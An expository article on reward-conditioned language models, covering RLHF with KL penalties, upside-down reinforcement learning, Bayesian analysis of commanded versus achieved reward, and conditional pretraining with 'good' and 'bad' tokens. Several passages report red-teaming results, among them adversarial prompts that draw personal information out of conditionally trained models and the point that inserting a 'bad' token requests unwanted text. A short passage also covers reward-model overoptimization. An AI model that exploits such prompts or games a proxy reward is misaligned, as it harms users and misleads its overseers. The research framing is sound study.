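# Reward-conditioned language models and their accuracy at commanded reward levels

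## What is reward-conditioned training?

In reward-conditioned training, a language model learns to predict a response from a prompt and a number that rates the response, called the *reward*. The reward can come from people, an automatic classifier, a fixed rule or a second model that imitates human ratings. After training, a user includes a reward with the prompt, and the model writes the kind of response that had that reward in training. The reward the user enters is the *commanded level*, and the reward the finished text receives is the *achieved level*.

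Most researchers who use the method command the top score because they want the best text the model can write. But they could also command any score between the lowest and highest seen in training. It is far less clear how well the method works at these intermediate scores. The question matters to anyone who wants a model to aim for "good enough" instead of "as high as possible".

### Language models, reward models and RLHF

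A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these steps, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Training lowers a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to real text. A token adds about 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.9, and about 2.30 if the model gave it probability 0.1. To generate text, a program draws one token at a time from the model's probabilities. The *base distribution* is the model's probability distribution over whole responses when the input contains no reward level.

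This loss does not distinguish good text from bad. A model trained on internet text also learns to reproduce falsehoods, insults and buggy code, so developers need another signal of quality. They usually use a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the standard method. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The researchers then trained a six-billion-parameter model so that the first response's score minus the second's gives the log-odds that a person prefers the first to the second. A gap of 1 means that about 73% of comparisons should favor the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means about 88%.

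That loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. The InstructGPT team chose the zero point by shifting the scale so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0. A command for "score 2" therefore has meaning only relative to a particular reward model. The scores are also noisy. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the preferences of people outside their training group with about 70% accuracy.

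Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses these scores as something to push upward. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Since the reward model is only an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, an unrestrained optimizer tends to find text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

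maximize: average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between each response's new and old probabilities, weighted by the new probabilities. The developer chooses β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its original distribution. Lambert describes RLHF as now just one part of the training that follows pretraining, alongside imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

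A small invented case shows what the penalty does. Suppose that a model has only three possible answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", and that raters have scored them 1, 3 and 5. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, derive the solution to a closely related problem: multiply each old probability by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Applied here, the rule gives these figures:

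| Answer | Score | Original model | RLHF, β = 4 | RLHF, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It just is." | 1 | 50% | 33% | 4% |
| "Air scatters sunlight." | 3 | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| "Air scatters blue light much more than red, so blue reaches the eye from all over the sky." | 5 | 20% | 35% | 80% |

With a weak KL penalty, the model mostly gives the best answer. With a strong one, the average score is about 3.1, but only a third of the answers score 3, and most of the rest are either the bad answer or the very good one. So a KL penalty reduces the push toward high scores but doesn't target a moderate score.

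### The same three answers with their scores attached

Reward-conditioned training starts from the same data and uses the scores differently. The developer writes each answer's score into its input: "score 1" goes with the prompt and the lazy answer, "score 3" with the prompt and the short correct answer, "score 5" with the prompt and the full explanation. Ordinary next-token training follows. The loss for a response y with prompt x and score r is

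−log p(y | x, r) = −[log p(y₁ | x, r) + log p(y₂ | x, r, y₁) + …]

averaged over the training examples. It is the usual language-model loss with one more item in the input. If the model gives the short answer a probability of 0.3 when the input says "score 3", the loss on that example is 1.20; at a probability of 0.9 it falls to 0.11. At generation time the user writes the wanted score in the same place. In this tiny case a well-trained model would answer a command of 3 with "Air scatters sunlight." nearly every time, which neither setting of β achieved. Real data contain many responses at each score, and Bayes' rule then determines what mixture of them a command should produce.

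The low-scoring answer stays in the data as a correct example of an answer that scores 1. The central idea of Kumar and colleagues' method is that behavior with a mediocre result is good training material for teaching a model to produce a mediocre result.

The training loss does not compare the commanded level with the achieved level, so it never penalizes a generated answer for missing its command. The score in each training input is always correct because it was measured on the text that follows. Any control over the level has to come from the statistics of the examples. If scores correlate with recognizable features of the text, the model predicts better by using them, but if a score adds little to what the prompt already reveals, the model can ignore it and reach almost the same loss.

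Some developers write the score as a number in plain text, while others add special reward tokens to the vocabulary, each standing for a band of scores. The coarsest version has only two bands. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put a "good" marker before every sentence or line of code whose reward reached a threshold and a "bad" marker before the others, then generated text after the "good" marker. Because a two-band scheme has no intermediate levels, it cannot show how accurately a model would match a commanded reward across a range.

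### Control codes and commanded returns

Researchers put other kinds of labels in a model's input before they put rewards there. In summarization and text simplification, they put tokens for the desired length or reading level in front of the source text. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann et al., 2019) extended this practice to a general language model with 1.63 billion parameters, trained on 140 gigabytes of text. Each stretch of text began with a *control code* for its origin, such as Wikipedia, a particular Reddit forum or Amazon reviews, and the model learned the probability of a text given its code. The codes came from structure already in the data, so nobody had to label anything by hand.

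Some of CTRL's control codes were numbers. After the code for reviews, a user could add "Rating: 5.0" and get praise for a hair product, or "Rating: 1.0" and get a complaint about a flimsy case. These ratings closely resemble commanded rewards, but they score the product rather than the review, and a one-star review can be excellent writing. Replacing the star rating with a score for the text itself turns the control code into a reward token.

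The other line of work comes from reinforcement learning, where a program takes a series of actions, collects rewards along the way and normally learns to maximize their sum, the *return*. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making the return an input instead of a prediction. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. They give the program commands such as "achieve this much return within this many steps", and they create training data by treating the return each episode yielded as the one it had been commanded to achieve. In their example, which has four states, a command for a return of 2 in one step calls for one action from the starting state, and a command for a return of 1 in one step calls for another. A command for a return of 1 in two steps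 calls for the first action again, because that action earns 2 points and the next step loses 1.

Kumar and colleagues developed nearly the same method at the same time. They alternated between training on the data collected so far and gathering new data with higher target values. Some variants performed well, but still significantly worse than the best conventional algorithms.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) then applied the idea to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It represents each episode as a sequence in which every step has three entries: the return still to be collected, the current state and the action. The network learns from recorded episodes to predict the actions. To use it, one chooses a target return for the whole episode and subtracts each reward as it arrives, so the input always includes the return still to be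 collected. The actual return can still be far from the target.

Later work also uses the term "reward-conditioned" for a largely different method. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026), the input describes which reward function applies, whereas in the method described here it specifies how much reward to obtain.

### What changes when the model writes a single response

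A language model in the standard setup has a much simpler task than a program playing a game. Lambert notes that one prompt and one completion make up the whole episode, the completion does not lead to another state, and a single reward covers the full response. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), which brought reward tokens to the fine-tuning of language models, also treats text generation as a one-step problem with no rewards to add up over time. The paper describes this simplification when it compares the method with the Decision Transformer.

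A fixed scoring program gives the same text the same score every time. This removes a source of error found in games with chance events, where a good return may reflect luck and the same actions may earn less next time. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight data do not guarantee optimal behavior in such games. Luck remains a factor when people do the scoring, since two raters may disagree about the same answer.

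It also removes a chance to adjust partway through. The Decision Transformer's input changes as rewards come in, so a model that is ahead of its target can aim for less reward in the remaining steps. A language model commanded to score 3 may write several hundred tokens before anyone scores the text. The command stays the same throughout, even if the opening sentences are already too good or too poor for that score.

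### Three questions about a reward dial

Discussions of these methods often merge three claims that need separate evidence: that the top setting gives good text, that higher commands give higher scores, and that a command for a given level produces that level. The invented figures below, for three models on a five-point scale, show how some of these claims can hold for a model while others fail. Each row is a *response curve*, which gives the average achieved level for each commanded level.

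| Commanded level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that ignores the command | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Model with a compressed range | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Model with an accurate dial | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

The three are indistinguishable at the top reward setting, which is where researchers usually test. The tutorial *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes setting the reward to its maximum as the normal way to use upside-down reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues likewise evaluate Quark with its highest reward token. Such results can show that the method competes with RLHF at producing good text, but a model that produced equally good text whatever reward was commanded would get the same results.

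Checking whether higher commands bring higher scores requires tests at several settings. Srivastava and colleagues ran such a test because they suspected that their agents might have learned only a single high-scoring behavior. They gave a trained agent a range of desired returns in a simulated moon landing and averaged the results of 100 episodes at each. Desired and obtained returns had a correlation of about 0.98, although some other agents failed to produce very low returns on command. The correlation is good evidence that the landing agent used its command, but weaker evidence of accuracy, because it measures how closely the points follow a straight line, which need not be the line where obtained and desired returns are equal. The compressed model in the table has a perfect correlation and still overshoots a command of 1 by two points.

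Measuring accuracy requires directly comparing the commanded and achieved reward levels on the same scale. Comparing the command with the average achieved level can still mislead. If a model answers a command of 3 with equal numbers of responses that score 1 and 5, its average is exactly 3, even though no response scores 3. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by taking the absolute difference between target and actual return in each episode before averaging. By that measure, the model in the example has an average error of two points.

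## What should a commanded level produce in theory?

Even a perfectly trained reward-conditioned model can miss the commanded level, because it learns to imitate all the training texts that carry a given label, including any that are mislabeled. Bayes' rule gives the exact mixture of responses, from which one can calculate an ideal model's response curve.

### Bayes' rule for a reward label

Let a be the label that states the reward of response y to prompt x. Then

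P(y | a, x) = P(a | x, y) × P(y | x) / P(a | x)

The left side is the probability that the ideal model writes y when the user commands level a. On the right, P(y | x) is how common the response is among all responses to that prompt, whatever their labels. P(a | x, y) is the probability that the scorer gives this response the label a. For a fixed scoring program it is either 0 or 1. For people it can lie anywhere in between. The denominator P(a | x) is the share of all responses that receive the label. It is the same for every y, so it only rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and the rule is often written without it:

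P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) × P(y | x)

Wang, Dong and colleagues derive this formula for language models in *HelpSteer2* (2024) and use it as the training target of SteerLM 2.0, a method for controlling several scored attributes at once. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues had found the same form for programs that take actions in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022). With unlimited data, such a program reweights the actions in its training data by how likely each was to lead to the commanded return. For scores on a continuous scale, probability densities replace the label probabilities, as in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

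One could sample from this distribution without reward-conditioned training. *BRAIn* (2024) describes the obvious way to get high-reward text, which is to draw responses from the original model and reject them until a good one appears. The same procedure works for any reward level if one keeps only responses whose label matches the command. Reward-conditioned training is meant to let the model sample from the same distribution in a single draw.

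The ordinary language-model loss leads there because it has two parts, as Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, shows for supervised training in general. For the texts with a given prompt and label,

average loss = entropy of the texts + KL(texts ‖ model)

Entropy measures how varied the texts are, and the model can't change it. The KL divergence is zero only when the model's probability for each response matches that response's frequency among those texts. So the model reaches the lowest possible loss when it reproduces the labeled training texts, including their mistakes, in their original proportions.

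P(y | x) here is the distribution of responses in the training data. If people or another model wrote those responses, a command reweights what those writers tend to produce, which may differ from what the model would have written before training. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary training reaches their target only when the training examples follow the matching distribution, which they generally don't.

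A real model also never reaches the minimum loss. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves a bound for the simplest kind of label, success or failure. In text generation, a model whose loss exceeds the minimum by Δ has a success rate within √(Δ/2) of the ideal model's. An excess of 0.02 therefore guarantees a success rate within ten percentage points of the ideal. This is hard to achieve because Δ is summed over the whole response, so a 200-token response allows an average excess of only 0.0001 per token.

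### Three responses and a noisy labeler

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, one weak, one fair and one strong. A labeler rates each one low, middle or high, which stand for rewards of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and is sometimes off by one level.

| Response | Base probability | True reward | P(low) | P(middle) | P(high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Fair | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
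| Strong | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Under a command, each new probability equals the base probability times the probability of the commanded label, divided by the sum of the three products.

| Command | Weak | Fair | Strong | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (low) | 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.630 | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 | 0.05 × 0 = 0 | 0.655 |
| 0.6 (middle) | 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.070 | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.200 | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.275 |
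| 0.9 (high) | 0.70 × 0 = 0 | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 | 0.070 |

Dividing each row by its sum gives the ideal model's output probabilities, and weighting the true rewards by those probabilities gives the average achieved level:

- Command 0.3: 0.962 × 0.3 + 0.038 × 0.6 ≈ 0.31
- Command 0.6: 0.255 × 0.3 + 0.727 × 0.6 + 0.018 × 0.9 ≈ 0.53
- Command 0.9: 0.357 × 0.6 + 0.643 × 0.9 ≈ 0.79

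The labeler labels the strong response correctly nine times out of ten, yet more than a third of the answers to a high command are only fair. The fair response is five times as common as the strong one, so occasionally mislabeling it as high accounts for 0.025 of the 0.070 in the bottom row. The low command is barely affected because weak responses far outnumber fair ones mislabeled as low.

Much of the gap between commanded and produced quality comes from the base probabilities. If all three responses were equally common, the same labeler would produce averages of 0.33, 0.60 and 0.87. If the strong response were ten times rarer than in the table, with the weak one taking up the difference, a high command would yield only 0.65. So with noisy labels, even a perfect learner's output at high commands shifts toward the common responses, and the shift grows as the commanded quality gets rarer.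 More training can't remove this shift, because a model that always answered a high command with the strong response would give zero probability to 36% of the texts with that label, and its loss would be infinite.

In two examples from reinforcement learning, the average return falls far short of the commanded return. In the first, from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the only available action gives a reward of 1 with a small probability ε and 0 otherwise. A user can command a return of 1 because some training episodes earned it, but the average return is still ε. Their general bound on the gap between commanded and average achieved return grows with the amount of randomness and shrinks as the commanded return becomes more common in the data; without randomness, it is zero. Russo's example has two actions, chosen equally often, that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Success is very weak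 evidence of which action was taken, so a program that imitates successes picks the better action only 50.5% of the time and raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

### Shrinkage on a continuous scale

With continuous scores the pull toward common responses has a simple formula. Suppose that the true rewards of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ, and that the label equals the true reward plus independent normal noise with mean zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this model for errors in reward models. It implies that

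expected true reward = μ + (label − μ) × Var(reward) / (Var(reward) + Var(noise))

If the true reward has mean 0 and variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, the fraction is 1/1.25 = 0.8. A command of 1 then yields an average true reward of 0.8, and a command of 2 yields 1.6. The response curve is a straight line through the origin with a slope of 0.8 instead of 1.

The shrinkage is toward the prompt's own mean. On a harder prompt, where the average response has a true reward of −1, a command of 2 yields −1 + 0.8 × 3 = 1.4. The same command can therefore produce different quality on different prompts even though the noise is the same.

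Agreement between raters gives a rough estimate of the shrinkage fraction in practice. In the normal model, the correlation between two raters' labels equals the shrinkage fraction for labels from one rater. Wang and colleagues report quadratic-weighted kappas, which behave much like correlations, of 0.79 for helpfulness and 0.43 for coherence. With labels from single ratings, true quality would be roughly four fifths as far from the average as the commanded level for helpfulness, and less than half as far for coherence. Both figures probably overstate the labels' reliability, since the team kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped responses on which annotators still differed widely. Averaging three independent ratings would cut the noise variance in the example to a third and raise the fraction from 0.8 to 0.92.

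*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same assumptions to relate the fraction to the usual test of a reward model, how often it ranks two responses correctly. A fraction of 0.8 corresponds to ranking about 85% of random pairs correctly. A reward model that ranked only 70% correctly would have a fraction of about 0.35, so a command one point above the average would raise true quality by about a third of a point.

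### The scorer's scale and the quality behind it

Whether a test reveals the shrinkage depends on what scores the outputs. If the same fixed reward model labeled the training texts and also scores the outputs, a perfect learner commanded to score 2 writes only texts that score 2, and the response curve has a slope of exactly one. True quality may still rise by only 0.8 for each commanded point, because the reward model's errors remain.

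Human raters make new errors each time they rate, so a second round of rating reveals some of the mistakes in the first. In the three-response example, raters would again label only 61% of the answers to a "high" command as "high" (0.357 × 0.1 + 0.643 × 0.9).

Measuring both kinds of accuracy takes two scorers. Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judgment and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels. In a footnote, they suggest giving a Decision Transformer different proxy scores as commands and recording the gold score for each, but they did not run that test. They instead optimized the proxy score by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of many samples. As the proxy score rose, the gold score first rose and then fell.

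Independent normal noise can't explain the fall, because the formula above always slopes upward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to proxy models that fail on text unlike their training data. The constant fraction is therefore most plausible for levels where the scorer was trained on plenty of text, and commands near the top may do worse than it predicts.

### Why a KL penalty gives a different distribution

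Bayes' rule also describes RLHF, but with different evidence. Write p(y) for the original probability of a response, q(y) for the new one and r(y) for its reward. The KL-penalized objective then rearranges to

average reward − β × KL(q ‖ p) = β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ p*)

where p*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here p* is the same reweighting as in the blue-sky example, and Z is the constant that makes p* sum to one. Z doesn't depend on q, so the objective is highest when q equals p*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for whole sequences of states, and Fan reaches the same result with calculus.

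Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret p* as a Bayesian posterior. The original model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and RLHF approximately combines them. The KL penalty matters in this interpretation because without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if many others are nearly as good.

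Reweighting by exp(r/β), or *exponential tilting*, and conditioning on a label both multiply each response's base probability by a factor. The tilting factor rises with reward for every positive β, so tilting always makes the better of two responses more likely relative to the worse one. The factor for a middle label, P(middle | x, y), however, is largest for middling responses and smaller for better and worse ones. The table shows the effect of both factors on the three responses, with β = 0.227 chosen so that tilting gives an average reward of 0.6. The number in brackets is the multiple by which each response's probability changed.

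| Response | True reward | Base | Command 0.6 | Tilting, β = 0.227 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.3 | 70% | 25% (× 0.36) | 30% (× 0.43) |
| Fair | 0.6 | 25% | 73% (× 2.9) | 40% (× 1.6) |
| Strong | 0.9 | 5% | 2% (× 0.36) | 30% (× 6.0) |
| Average reward | | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Average distance from 0.6 | | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The tilted model's average reward matches the commanded level exactly, while the conditioned model's is 0.07 too low. But 60% of the tilted model's answers are weak or strong, compared with 27% of the conditioned model's, and the conditioned model's typical error is less than half as large. The conditioned model is therefore better for someone who wants a fair answer every time, even though the tilted model would score better on a test that reported only averages. Changing β can't raise the tilted model's share of fair answers, which is already at its maximum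 of 40% in this example.

In the normal model, tilting shifts the whole reward distribution upward without narrowing it. At β = 0.625, the average true reward is 1.6 and the standard deviation is still 1. A command of 2 with noisy labels also gives an average of 1.6, but the standard deviation is 0.45, so about two thirds of the outputs fall between 1.15 and 2.05. Commanding 2.5 instead would raise the average to 2 without changing the spread.

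Conditioning gives a narrower spread than tilting, but it needs a larger KL divergence to reach the same average reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that when rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a KL divergence of K can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). Tilting reaches this limit exactly, so when σ = 1 it reaches an average of 1.6 with a divergence of 1.28. Conditioning needs about 1.68 because it also has to move probability away from responses whose rewards are too high or too low.

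Kumar and colleagues connect the two distributions by splitting the tilted one into a distribution over returns and a distribution over behavior given each return. With error-free labels, tilting is the same as picking a commanded level at random, with odds that favor high levels, and then writing a typical response of that level. The tilted model in the table is equivalent to commanding 0.3 30% of the time, 0.6 40% of the time and 0.9 30% of the time. A reward-conditioned model lets the user choose the level instead.

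RLHF can also aim at a middle level if the developer changes the reward. With log P(a | x, y) as the reward and β = 1, the factor exp(r/β) becomes P(a | x, y), and the optimum is the conditioned distribution. For labels with normally distributed noise, this amounts to penalizing the squared distance between a response's true reward and the command. Korbak, Perez and Buckley also allow yes-or-no evidence, which keeps acceptable texts in their original proportions and removes the rest. Applied to a band of scores, this gives the distribution that a reward token for that band should produce when the labels contain no errors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that people usually would not want to maximize reward without limit for the conditions they want RLHF to impose.

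These equivalences hold for the distribution that maximizes the objective. They do not prove the stronger claim that models trained with RLHF in practice are best understood as conditional models, a distinction Korbak (2024) makes in *Aligning language models with human preferences*.

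## How are preference labels used during pretraining?

The simplest reward label has two values, good and bad. Korbak and colleagues added such labels during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from raw text. Generating text after the "good" label cut the average toxicity of the output by 92%, with little loss of ability on most tests. Later studies added finer scores to the training text but did not test whether commanding a middle score produces text with that score.

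### From a score to a "good" token

An automatic scorer rates each sentence or line of code, and a threshold on that reward determines whether a "good" or a "bad" token goes in front of it. About 1% of these segments get no token, so that the model also trains on plain text. The training loss covers the two tokens as well as the text, so the model also learns to predict the tokens themselves. When the model generates text after "good", the researchers set the probability of "bad" to zero so that it can't produce that token and continue with low-reward text.

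For prose, the researchers also blocked the model from generating the "good" token, so the "good" at the start had to apply to the whole passage. For Python code, they let the model write "good" before each new line and deleted these tokens afterward.

"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" tested three kinds of unwanted text. For toxicity, the reward was minus a classifier's estimated probability that the text was toxic. For personal information, it was minus the number of names, email addresses, card numbers and similar items detected per character. For code, it was minus the number of violations per character of PEP 8, the standard Python style guide. Each model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, which is small by current standards.

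Korbak and colleagues compared this method, conditional training, with ordinary pretraining and four other ways to use the same scores. The table also shows each model's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after the researchers trained the models further for those tests.

| Method | What happens to low-scoring text | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-information models |
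|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | Model learns it like any other text | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | Model learns it after a "bad" token | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | Developer deletes documents with a low average score | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood training | Training lowers the probability of its tokens | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Reward-weighted regression | It counts for less in the loss | 58.2 | 70.1 |
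| Advantage-weighted regression | It counts for less if its reward is below a predicted value | 66.0 | 72.7 |

Across 4,096 samples per model, average toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. The same classifier labeled the training text and scored the samples, so its mistakes wouldn't show up in these figures. To measure ability, the team calculated how far each model's probabilities were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. On the toxicity task, conditional training beat the four alternatives on both measures. On the other two tasks, no alternative beat it on both, though filtering produced cleaner Python. Conditional training reduced programming ability somewhat. On HumanEval, a set of coding problems, only filtering matched ordinary pretraining, and only when each model had 100 attempts per problem.

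Reward-weighted regression applies the previous section's exponential tilting to pretraining by multiplying each sentence's loss by exp(reward/β). It reduced unwanted text only slightly. For toxicity, β was set to 1, which helps explain the small effect, because a sentence that the classifier scores as certainly toxic still has 37% of the weight of a harmless one. Marking that sentence with a "bad" token instead removes it from the "good" distribution altogether.

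### Why label bad text instead of deleting it?

In theory, filtering and conditional training aim at similar output, because both keep acceptable text in roughly its original proportions. But a filter that deletes whole documents also deletes the harmless sentences and facts in them. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), toxicity limits of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents in a web corpus. With labels, a model can still learn grammar and facts from a rude sentence without learning to produce similar text after the label "good".

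*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) made a fairer comparison by replacing the deleted text with the same amount of non-toxic text. It measured the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. Compared with ordinary pretraining, filtering lowered this chance by 17%, and labeling samples with phrases such as "This is a non-toxic post" lowered it by 61%. Most of the reduction from labeling depended on putting the phrase in the prompt at generation time.

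Deleting harmful text from the training data can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model only on text that scored 0. After further training on harmless math problems, this model complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on everything. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. Rewriting the harmful text in an educational style and adding refusals and moral explanations lowered the rate to 20.0%.

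Deleting undesirable text instead of labeling it has the clear advantage that nobody can prompt the model for what it never learned. A conditionally trained model also learns the kind of text that follows the "bad" token, so anyone who can insert that token can request it. This matters most for dangerous technical knowledge. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding documents about well-behaved AI improved behavior more than filtering out discussions of misbehaving AI, but still recommends filtering especially harmful material in some cases.

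### Labels from the start and under attack

Developers usually introduce preferences after pretraining. To test that order, Korbak and colleagues trained models on unlabeled text for the first 50% or 90% of training and on labeled text for the rest, so every model saw the same total amount. The model trained with labels throughout wrote 1.3 items of personal information per thousand characters, compared with 1.8 when only the last half of the text was labeled and 2.3 when only the last tenth was. Labeling from the start also gave better results on the other two tasks. The team tried RLHF but left it out of the comparison because it wasn't competitive with the simpler finetuning methods.

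Maini and colleagues found a similar gap with a single tag for harmful text. After the same further training on math, the model complied with about 8% of harmful requests if the tag had been present since pretraining and about 30% if it first appeared during finetuning. The tag differs from a commanded level because the developer inserts it throughout harmful passages, and during generation a search procedure drops the half of the candidate continuations that the model predicts are most likely to lead to the tag. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that this procedure gives the safest output when tags and the other safety data are present from the beginning of pretraining.

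Korbak and colleagues also attacked their models with prompts that a second language model wrote to draw out unwanted text. The attack ran for ten rounds, using the most successful earlier prompts as examples. In the tests for toxicity and personal information, conditionally trained models produced up to ten times less unwanted text than ordinary ones. The model trained with labels throughout revealed as much personal information after ten rounds as a model trained with labels only in finetuning revealed after one. But the scores for unwanted text were still rising in the last round.

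The results for the worst single prompts are less reassuring. On toxicity, the most effective prompt got an average score of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the conditionally trained one. On personal information, the conditionally trained model did worse, scoring 0.058 compared with 0.036 for the ordinary model. The most effective prompt against it was a list of email addresses, which evidently outweighed the single "good" token at the start.

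*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this kind of failure. A model without labels must infer from the preceding text what sort of document it is continuing, so whoever writes that text influences the inference. A label placed in the text as a token has to compete with that influence. The paper's model, with about three billion parameters, receives its labels through a separate network that the text can't alter. It kept to its settings under adversarial prompts that defeated both ordinary instructions and direct edits to the internal activity of comparable models.

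### What does the threshold discard?

A scheme with only two tokens, "good" and "bad", has no intermediate reward levels to test. Korbak and colleagues generated text only after "good", so their results don't show the quality of text generated after "bad".

The thresholds were also very strict. For personal information and code, the threshold was zero, so a single detected item made a sentence "bad". The personal information detector also flagged place names, so a sentence mentioning Paris got the same token as one containing a credit card number. For toxicity, the published threshold corresponds to a toxicity probability of about 0.00056.

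Using only two labels limits how precisely a user can control the output. Suppose that 90% of sentences in a corpus have a toxicity of 0.0002, 8% have 0.01 and 2% have 0.8, and that the first group is labeled "good" and the other two "bad". Given the command "bad", an ideal model would write a sentence scoring 0.01 80% of the time and one scoring 0.8 20% of the time. The average would be 0.168, a score that no sentence in the corpus has, and a user who wants 0.01 could not ask for it specifically. A third token for the middle group would solve the problem in this case.

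Finer bands are harder to use with real data because scores can be unevenly distributed. In Prabhumoye and colleagues' corpus, 73.6% of samples had a toxicity score below 0.2 and only 4.14% scored 0.5 or more. If the scores were split into ten bands of equal width, the top five would share that 4.14%. Quark avoids this shortage by putting an equal number of examples in each band. The scorer's errors must also be small compared with the width of a band, or the tokens for neighboring bands will mark nearly the same mixture of texts.

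Another obstacle is that labels are often attached to single sentences, while a user usually wants a passage with a certain overall score. Sentence labels teach the model what a mildly rude sentence looks like, but Prabhumoye and colleagues found that averaging the toxicity scores of a document's parts doesn't give an accurate score for the whole. A model could therefore match the commanded score in every sentence and still produce a passage with the wrong overall score.

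### Did later work use more than two levels?

Google's PaLM 2 (2023) was an early example of a large language model trained with toxicity tokens at scale. Korbak and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that its developers got good results with tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open training corpus, notes that PaLM 2's developers used Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer, but did not disclose the threshold or the unit of text they scored. Neither account gives the number of toxicity levels or the size of the effect.

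Prabhumoye and colleagues' second method writes labels such as "toxicity: 0.1" before the text, but it uses only two values. Samples that scored below 0.1 could get the label 0.1, samples at 0.5 or above could get 0.5 even if they scored 0.8, and the 61% in between got none. The tests commanded only the low value. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes the method as writing each text's actual score, which would make the label graded, but it too used only the lowest setting, "toxicity: 0", at generation time.

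Several studies from 2025 and 2026 used graded quality labels, but none commanded each level and then scored the resulting text on the label's own scale. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, labeled web pages with a score for educational value and commanded only the top score, 5. The command had little effect when a language model judged the continuations on a ten-point scale. For health prompts, the average was 8.20 with or without the command. For history prompts, the average rose from 5.36 without the command to 5.67 with it, about as much as the judge's scores varied between repeated runs.

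A follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), used the finest scale, comparing three quality levels with two-digit scores from 25 to 50. With the two-digit scores, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark results of ordinary training on 100 billion. The three levels brought no noticeable gain. Those tests left the label empty, so they show that fine scores help a model learn but don't show that it can write text to match a given score. When the score was placed after the text instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter model predicted both digits very accurately. It can evidently recognize small differences in this score, which is a precondition for producing them on command.

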